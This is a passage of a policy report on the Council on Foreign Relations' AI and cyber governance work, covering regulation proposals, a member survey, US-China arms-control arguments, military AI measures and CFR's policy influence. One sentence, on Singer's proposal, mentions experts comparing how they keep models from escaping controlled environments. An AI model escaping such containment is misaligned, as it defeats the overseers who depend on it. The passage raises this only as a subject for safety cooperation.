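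The science of testing is also immature, so Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on a single day. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. They don't explain who could block the release of a model that failed, which is a large gap in a plan for a regulator.

Segal is more worried about government overreach, which he thinks could slow innovation. His main example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk even as its Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. In June 2026, the government also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the company withdrew Fable from the public. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard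 Truths About AI Governance* uses this second case to examine the weaknesses of American regulation.

Both were improvised decisions about a single company. Segal wants predictability, and a regulator with published rules and a fixed review period could provide more of it. He also worries that sudden breakthroughs could catch governments unprepared, because the laboratories know their models best. That is a good reason to guarantee access for outside evaluators. If he and Duffy disagree, it is most likely about unreleased models, where the government would learn the most from access but also intrude the most on the companies.

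### Lessons from cyberspace for international rules

The program worked on cyber norms, which are non-binding rules for how states behave in cyberspace, long before it worked on AI. In 2015 a United Nations expert group that included the United States, China and Russia agreed that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. CFR's 2022 task force on cyber policy, which Segal directed, concluded that such norms do more to unite friends than to restrain adversaries. The program's later account of Chinese malware in American water and power systems supports that conclusion, although dormant malware may not technically violate the norm. An AI agreement with similarly broad wording would probably have the same weakness.

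Nguyen and colleagues see technical standards as part of the competition with China. They expect American models to compete abroad with cheaper systems built to "someone else's standards", and hope a trusted American certificate would help. But they doubt that Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Segal says companies could set technical and safety standards before governments do.

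Existing international bodies don't bring together the two main AI powers, the United States and China. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, excludes China (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). China has proposed its own world AI organization. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

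### What foreign policy experts expect by 2035

For the July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey, Brandt, Segal and their research associates emailed CFR's individual and corporate members and members of the Council of Councils, a CFR network of foreign policy institutes. They received 362 responses between April 30 and June 16, and 237 of them covered every section.

Respondents to CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, moved two sliders from zero to 100. On the governance slider, zero meant common rules enforced in all major countries, and 100 meant that each major country ran its own competing system. The published results reverse this scale so that high scores mean coherence. The mean coherence score was 32, equivalent to 68 on the original slider, and more than 80 percent of respondents scored coherence below 50.

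The other slider ran from two or three actors able to build frontier AI to dozens. Forty-six percent expected concentration and 54 percent expected diffusion. Only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60, so most people leaned clearly one way. The 54 percent apparently includes everyone on that side of the midpoint, so they did not all necessarily expect dozens of frontier developers.

Only 32 percent of the 95 respondents aged 65 or older expected concentration, compared with 61 percent of the 65 aged 35 to 49 and 53 percent of the 64 aged 50 to 64 (about 57 percent of the two younger groups combined). The overall majority for diffusion therefore depends on the oldest respondents, who made up 41 percent of those who gave their age.

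Respondents were also mostly based in North America (84 percent of those who answered the demographic questions). In the same group, 73 percent rated themselves highly familiar with international relations, compared with 39 percent for technical AI. The survey is decent evidence of what CFR's members and partner institutes expect, but weak evidence of what AI researchers or governments elsewhere expect. In a popular summary, CFR wrote that experts agree governance "is failing", though the question they answered was about 2035.

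When asked what would drive a binding international framework if one appeared, the largest group of respondents chose a US–China agreement. The other options included a UN-led process. More than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and 53 percent thought a US–China conflict would fragment it.

### McGuire's conditions for a treaty with China

McGuire doubts that a US–China agreement is possible yet. He was once the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. His argument in CFR's *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, from September 24, 2026, has four steps:

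1. The United States leads by six months to a year, and China still believes it can overtake.
2. Both governments think leadership in AI is vital to their survival as powers, so each puts it ahead of reducing shared risks.
3. Countries have signed treaties limiting strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal, or after one decided it couldn't win the competition.
4. China will therefore accept limits only once it concludes that it can't catch up, and Washington should work to convince it of that.

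His history is mostly about nuclear weapons. The SALT II, START and New START treaties set equal limits for the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. SALT I let the Soviets keep more missiles but let the Americans put more warheads on each of theirs. His main example of an unequal deal is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, because Mikhail Gorbachev had decided that his country couldn't afford to continue the arms race.

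The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 fits less well. McGuire notes that it put identical restrictions on both countries after each had tested extensively. But the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads, and the Soviet Union was still trying to catch up. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space but allowed them underground, so both countries could continue developing weapons. It shows that unequal rivals can agree on narrow limits, though not necessarily on limits that would decide the race.

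The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a harder test of McGuire's theory. Five countries signed it, so it falls outside McGuire's list of bilateral treaties, but it capped battleships, the most important strategic weapon of the day. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, believed Japan couldn't afford a building race with the Americans, as McGuire's theory would predict. But Britain had the world's largest navy and still accepted equality with the United States. It was short of money and could see that American shipyards might outbuild it, so one could say that it too had concluded it would lose. The theory would then have to cover a leading country that fears being overtaken, as well as a trailing country that doesn't think it can catch up.

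In return for accepting the limits, Japan got a promise from Britain and the United States not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made Japan safer close to home. McGuire's strategy relies much more on pressure. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Other countries that accept limits because they feel weak may also abandon them when they feel stronger.

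McGuire had made much the same case before Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommended a dialogue confined to safety, combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls. McGuire thought much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both countries, he argued, and would be more likely to comply for fear of being caught and punished.

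Two facts in that article are awkward for McGuire's argument. Chinese military strategists believe that Soviet concessions in arms control contributed to the Soviet Union's decline, so if China falls behind, it might refuse to make concessions as Gorbachev did. McGuire also writes that nuclear talks produced nothing substantive until the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which the American and Soviet governments signed two agreements within nine months. Shared fear seems to have mattered more there than either country's view of who was winning. McGuire recognizes that a disaster could lead to agreement but reasonably rejects waiting for one.

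Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predicts the opposite, that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, though he too wants Washington to use threats to get a mutual agreement. The host of CFR's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* suggested to McGuire that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might become a model within two or three years. The treaty mainly keeps weapons from countries that don't have them, so it would be a better model for stopping the spread of dangerous AI than for limiting the two leading countries.

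### Whether smaller agreements are possible now

Two weeks before McGuire's September article, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment criticized the view that China must be desperate before talks can succeed. His *Foreign Policy* essay, *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026), proposed small agreements on preventing extreme risks, managing crises and developing verification tools. Experts could compare how they test models and how they stop them from escaping controlled environments, without revealing how to bypass safeguards or how their models work. Singer thinks these agreements would build trust for larger ones. His stronger argument is that a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen threatens both countries whichever one built it, so each has its own reason to cooperate.

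MacCarthy and Schonander want even less, only regular exchanges of technical advice with no bargaining. They criticize McGuire for treating the talks as an arms negotiation, but this partly misreads him, since he wanted the May summit only to create conditions for a later agreement. All three want to keep export controls off the agenda. They also agree that the 2024 talks in Geneva went wrong because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent diplomats. According to McGuire, the diplomats complained about chip controls.

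Events since then give Singer some support. After the September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold an AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish basic safety rules, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Neither outlet reported any limit on how powerful either country's AI models may be, so McGuire could still be right about that harder kind of agreement.

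### Military AI

In a 2021 article in *The Washington Quarterly*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a former CFR research fellow, argued for confidence-building measures, which are meant to reduce the risk of war by accident or misunderstanding. Horowitz and Paul Scharre gave a fuller list that year in a paper for the Center for a New American Security. Militaries could exchange information about how they test AI, to reduce the danger that competition pushes them to use unreliable systems. Governments could also promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, so that a software error couldn't start a nuclear war.

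Another proposal is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles, modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. If an uncrewed ship swerves toward another country's vessel, that vessel's crew may not know whether someone ordered the maneuver or the software failed. Agreed rules for such encounters would make a mistaken response less likely. Kahn developed this idea in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023.

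Only part of this work came from CFR. Horowitz wrote his 2021 papers at the University of Pennsylvania, before he worked at the Pentagon and took his current post at CFR. Kahn was at CFR when the *Washington Quarterly* article appeared and when she wrote about AI and nuclear weapons for *War on the Rocks* in 2022.

Governments have adopted some similar measures. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that calls for testing, human responsibility and the ability to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty countries had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither country made its commitment conditional on the other's. McGuire calls the nuclear commitment sensible but doubts it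 can be a model for other agreements, because he thinks neither country would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

His objection applies less to Horowitz and Kahn's other proposals, which would let militaries keep using AI. In September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. A working hotline could help after a collision between autonomous vehicles, but preventing one would require rules for encounters between them.

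## Evidence of influence on US policy, and the criticisms

The US government has adopted several policies that CFR's fellows and task forces favored, but that alone doesn't show that CFR influenced the decisions. A scholar who takes a government job clearly has access, though the administration may have hired someone who already agreed with it. A document the scholar drafts in that job is better evidence because readers can compare it with the scholar's earlier work, but other agencies edit such documents and superiors approve them. Testimony to Congress shows little more than that a committee wanted to hear from the witness. Adoption of a recommendation is the most persuasive evidence if the proposal was distinctive and few others were making it.

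The best evidence of influence comes from Segal's work on internet policy, because it includes people, a document and at least one recommendation that Congress later acted on.

### The task force that gave up on the global internet

In 2013 Segal directed a task force whose report, *Defending an Open, Global, Secure, and Resilient Internet*, recommended that Washington build an alliance around the goal of such an internet and write the free flow of information into trade agreements. In July 2022 a second Council task force abandoned that goal. Its report, *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace*, which Segal also wrote, declared that "the era of the global internet is over" and that American policies to promote an open internet had failed.

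The task force also blamed countries other than China and Russia. Sixty countries had together shut off the internet temporarily more than nine hundred times in seven years, India most often. Germany could fine platforms up to €50 million for leaving up clearly criminal content. European courts had twice struck down agreements for moving personal data to the United States, citing American surveillance.

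It proposed a foreign policy with three parts. The United States would form a coalition of countries that let data flow under agreed privacy rules. It would put more pressure on adversaries, including through cyber operations, while promising not to attack certain targets. It would also fix problems at home, for example by giving internet providers incentives to remove malicious traffic.

The task force thought that access to a large digital trade bloc would attract countries such as Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa better than a definition of democracy would, so its proposed coalition would not be an alliance of democracies. Sixty-one countries had joined Washington that April in a declaration on the future of the internet, but most were European, and those four had stayed out.

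The task force called for more pressure because existing methods had a poor record. By 2019, American indictments of foreign hackers had led to only five arrests. The task force thought sanctions had done no better because Washington had chosen the wrong targets or hadn't hurt them enough.

### From the task force to the State Department

Nathaniel Fick, the task force's co-chair, became the first US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy later in 2022. He led the State Department's cyberspace bureau until January 2025, according to Defense One's *Read the State Department's new org chart* (2025). The task force did not create the bureau, which opened three months before the report. Biden had also nominated Fick by the time the report came out, so its publication can't explain his appointment.

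Segal worked with him as a senior adviser from April 2023 to June 2024 and led development of the department's international strategy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington nonprofit, gave Segal an award for that work in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Secretary of State Antony Blinken presented the State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* on May 6, 2024. The strategy has much in common with the task force report but contradicts the report's central claim.

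| Subject | Task force report, 2022 | State Department strategy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The open internet | The global internet is over, and the US can't reverse its division | The goal is still an "open, interoperable, secure, and reliable Internet" |
| Partners | A coalition based on trusted data flows | "Digital solidarity" with anyone committed to open, safe and secure technology, with much more emphasis on human rights |
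| Data and trade | A new digital trade agreement, and privacy rules compatible with Europe's | Opposition to data localization, mostly through existing forums and agreements |
| Cybercrime | A new international center with ties to military hackers | Existing treaties and a ransomware coalition of nearly sixty countries |
| Cyber aid | A separate line in the foreign aid budget | A new fund that Congress had just created |
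| Norms | More useful for uniting friends than restraining adversaries | "The core of our vision", though "not self-enforcing" |
| Nuclear command systems | Talks with China and Russia on putting them off limits to hackers | No proposal |
| Repairs at home | Incentives for internet providers, faster warrants, more training | A general call for consistency at home |
| AI | More research and shared military testing among allies | Common principles, safety testing and aid to poorer countries |

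The clearest match between the task force's recommendations and later US policy is the money for cyber aid. The task force had asked Congress to add a line for it to the State Department's funding bill. Congress authorized a fund for cyber and digital assistance in 2023 and funded it through that bill in 2024. The task force may have helped, but the department had its own reasons to want the money after helping Ukraine, Albania and Costa Rica recover from cyberattacks.

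Other similarities come from shared sources. Both documents use former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe's idea of free data flows "with trust", which the G7 had already taken up. The strategy's main slogan, "digital solidarity", also came from outside CFR. The strategy's first endnote credits it to Pablo Chavez, who proposed it in *Lawfare* in June 2022, shortly before the task force published its report.

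The strategy differs from the task force report more than their shared vocabulary suggests. It acknowledges that governments are "closing and siloing the Internet", but it still supports the open network and its loose system of governance. CSIS's *A New Future for Digital Solidarity?* described the strategy's approach as multilateral and centered on human rights, a description that would not fit the task force report well. The strategy also leaves out the task force's proposed bargain with Europe, in which Washington would promote European-style privacy principles and European governments would stop requiring companies to store data locally.

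The task force's first recommendation was a trade agreement that would protect data flows and stop governments from demanding companies' source code. But in October 2023 the US trade representative withdrew American support for such rules at the World Trade Organization, so State Department officials could hardly have proposed them as new policy seven months later, regardless of Segal's views.

The strategy says much more about AI than the task force report. The task force warned that AI and other new technologies would "increase strategic instability", and its recommendations mostly concerned keeping a technological lead. The strategy says the AI revolution may move even faster than the internet's did, and it lists risks including disinformation, discrimination and better surveillance tools. It calls for more countries and companies to adopt the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced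 AI. It also supports joint work by the American and British AI safety institutes on measuring risks, and a task force on labeling AI-generated content.

These ideas came largely from Biden's 2023 executive order and the diplomacy around it. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, four months after the task force reported, and governments were responding to it. The strategy doesn't cover limits on selling AI chips to China, although the first broad controls had been in place for nineteen months. It is therefore weak evidence of CFR's influence on AI policy, though it does show that one of CFR's scholars had a leading part in writing a major statement of American technology diplomacy.

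### What happened after January 2025

The strategy set priorities for three to five years, but Biden left office eight months later. On his first day, Trump revoked the executive order behind much of the strategy's AI agenda. In June 2025 his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, dropping "safety" from the title.

The bureau had reported to the deputy secretary of state. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganization that moved it under the office for economic growth. A court blocked the accompanying layoffs until the Supreme Court allowed them in July, according to Nextgov's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025).

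On July 11 the department fired between nine and eleven of the bureau's staff, including five of the eight people who worked on relations with individual countries and regions, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It moved the team responsible for cyber norms to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats and effectively closed the office for internet freedom. It also fired all five civil servants in a separate office that coordinated diplomacy on AI and quantum computing. The department said many of the offices it was eliminating were outdated or duplicated others. Chris Painter, the top US cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, called the changes "short-sighted and illogical" because cyber and digital issues depend on one another.

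The ambassador's post stayed empty for more than eighteen months. The Senate confirmed Adam Cassady on August 7, 2026, by 51 votes to 47, in a package of more than seventy nominees (Matishak, 2026, *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*). At his hearing, Cassady spoke of working with "trusted partners" on "secure, resilient and open digital ecosystems", which is similar to the language of the 2024 strategy. But he took over a smaller bureau, and it was unclear how much influence he would have.

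### The CHIPS Act, chip sales and testimony

The CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, partly resembles what Segal's 2019 task force proposed, though this does not prove that the task force influenced it. Both treated public spending on technology as a matter of national security, and the act authorized large increases for science agencies. It also gave the State Department $500 million to work with other countries on secure semiconductor supply chains and telecommunications, a modest version of the task force's proposed technology alliance.

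But Congress never provided all the science money it had authorized, and federal research spending stayed well below the task force's target. The final law also left out a House proposal, which the task force had wanted, to make it easier for foreigners with advanced science degrees to get permanent residence. The act's largest appropriation was $39 billion to subsidize chip factories, whereas the task force had concentrated on research and education.

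Many others were pressing for the law. Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young had introduced a bill to expand federal research in 2020. Chip companies lobbied for subsidies, which carmakers had reason to support because of the pandemic chip shortage. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for similar spending in 2021. Segal's 2022 task force also urged Congress to pass the legislation, after each chamber had already approved a version. CFR's task forces added respectable bipartisan support to a large campaign, but the law would probably have passed without them.

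The fellows who opposed chip sales to China had even less visible success. McGuire's criticism of the H200 sales didn't stop the Commerce Department from permitting them in January 2026. Matishak reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the department's export controls, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that "very few" H200s had reached China. Beijing's reluctance to approve purchases explains the low number at least as well as US criticism of the sales does.

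The tighter rule of November 2026 was much closer to what McGuire wanted, but it came only after the Megaspeed scandal. His arguments may have helped officials decide what to do once the scandal forced them to act, but no public record shows this. He almost certainly had more effect on export controls when he helped write them in government.

Segal's testimony has been mostly about China. On April 15, 2011, he testified before the House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations at a hearing on Chinese cyberattacks and the theft of American technology. In 2020 he testified about China's alternative model for governing the internet before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created. The 2022 task force report also covered this subject, describing how Beijing promotes state control of the internet through the United Nations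 and by training foreign officials. Neither appearance is known to have led to a particular law.

Testimony about an agency's work may not protect the agency from layoffs. On April 29, 2025, a week after Rubio announced his reorganization, Love-Grayer (2025), speaking for Congress's auditors, described the cyberspace bureau's work to a House subcommittee in *Cyber Diplomacy*. The layoffs followed in July.

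### Objections to the 2022 report

Some of the best objections came from inside the task force. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, signed the report but wrote in an added statement that it could have gone further on norms. He noted that countries took two to three decades after Hiroshima to reach agreements on nuclear weapons, and did so out of self-interest rather than good will. He argued that adversaries still need to communicate even if the open global internet is over. Nye suggested a norm against attacking the internet's core infrastructure, an idea from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace. Amy Zegart of Stanford and Guillermo Christensen joined his statement.

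The Council on Foreign Relations report contains some evidence for Nye's view. In September 2015 Xi Jinping agreed with Barack Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its companies. The security firm FireEye counted sixty intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. Part of that decline may have had other causes, since the count starts more than two years before the agreement. The task force also stressed that the improvement didn't last, since American prosecutors charged two hackers linked to Chinese intelligence with a huge theft campaign in 2018. Still, the agreement, which followed American threats of sanctions, may have restrained China for a time.

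Announcing that the global internet has ended is also risky, because China and Russia have long argued that each state should control its own network, and an American retreat could make their position look normal. The State Department warned in its strategy that adversaries would fill the gap if Washington stopped leading in international bodies. The task force replied that its coalition would preserve most of the open internet's benefits for members, and that Washington could do little to stop authoritarian governments from building something separate. That argument is reasonable for China but less convincing for countries that haven't chosen a model, because a coalition with entry conditions might exclude the ones that most need persuading.

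### Who benefits from the advice

Critics also say that task force members sometimes recommend policies that would help their employers. The sharpest criticism of this kind concerns a CFR task force on economic security, which published its report in November 2025. Its chairs were former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, former deputy treasury secretary Justin Muzinich and James Taiclet, the head of the weapons maker Lockheed Martin. They wanted the government to help move production of data center components to the United States, buy quantum computers through the Pentagon and build a network of biotechnology factories, according to CFR's *Leading the Race for Tomorrow's Technologies* (2025).

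Jonathan Hillman, a CFR senior fellow, directed this report. As far as the public record shows, Segal's program did not produce it. CFR's announcement doesn't mention the program, and Hillman was not on the program's June 2026 staff list.

Responsible Statecraft's *Booming tech sector wants govt intervention for 'national security'* examined the task force members' business interests. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained foreign policy. The article pointed out that Lockheed gets 73 percent of its revenue from the US government and that Muzinich runs an investment firm with technology holdings. Other members worked for venture capital firms that invest in AI and biotechnology. The task force had proposed loan guarantees for technology start-ups and $900 million in grants for factories that make circuit boards for AI servers.

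The article is most persuasive on disclosure. The task force listed Thomas Donilon by the White House job he left in 2013, although he was vice chairman of BlackRock, which was investing billions in AI infrastructure. It listed Michèle Flournoy under her consulting firm but not as a director of the defense contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. Readers would want to know both facts when deciding how much to trust a call for subsidies.

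The article doesn't show that anyone changed a recommendation for personal gain, and people who know these industries well often work in them. It includes no response from CFR. CFR generally has members take part as individuals and lists their affiliations only to identify them, but this doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The task force argued that government intervention is most clearly justified where markets fail. This limit is sensible, but investors have an obvious interest in how broadly the government defines a market failure.

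The same question applies to Segal's 2022 task force. Two of its members worked for Google, and others came from Salesforce and Cloudflare. The task force's report recommended trade rules against forcing companies to store data locally, which would save money for companies that sell cloud services across borders. CFR disclosed those employers, and scholars with no such stake also signed the report, so this case is less serious than the one in 2025.

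CFR bans corporate money for research projects, so a company can't pay for a particular study. The ban doesn't cover task force members' outside interests, and corporate membership fees still help fund the organization that employs the fellows. There is little sign that this money determines what the fellows write about AI. McGuire has campaigned against sales that Nvidia badly wanted, and Duffy and her co-authors want to keep AI companies from controlling testing standards.
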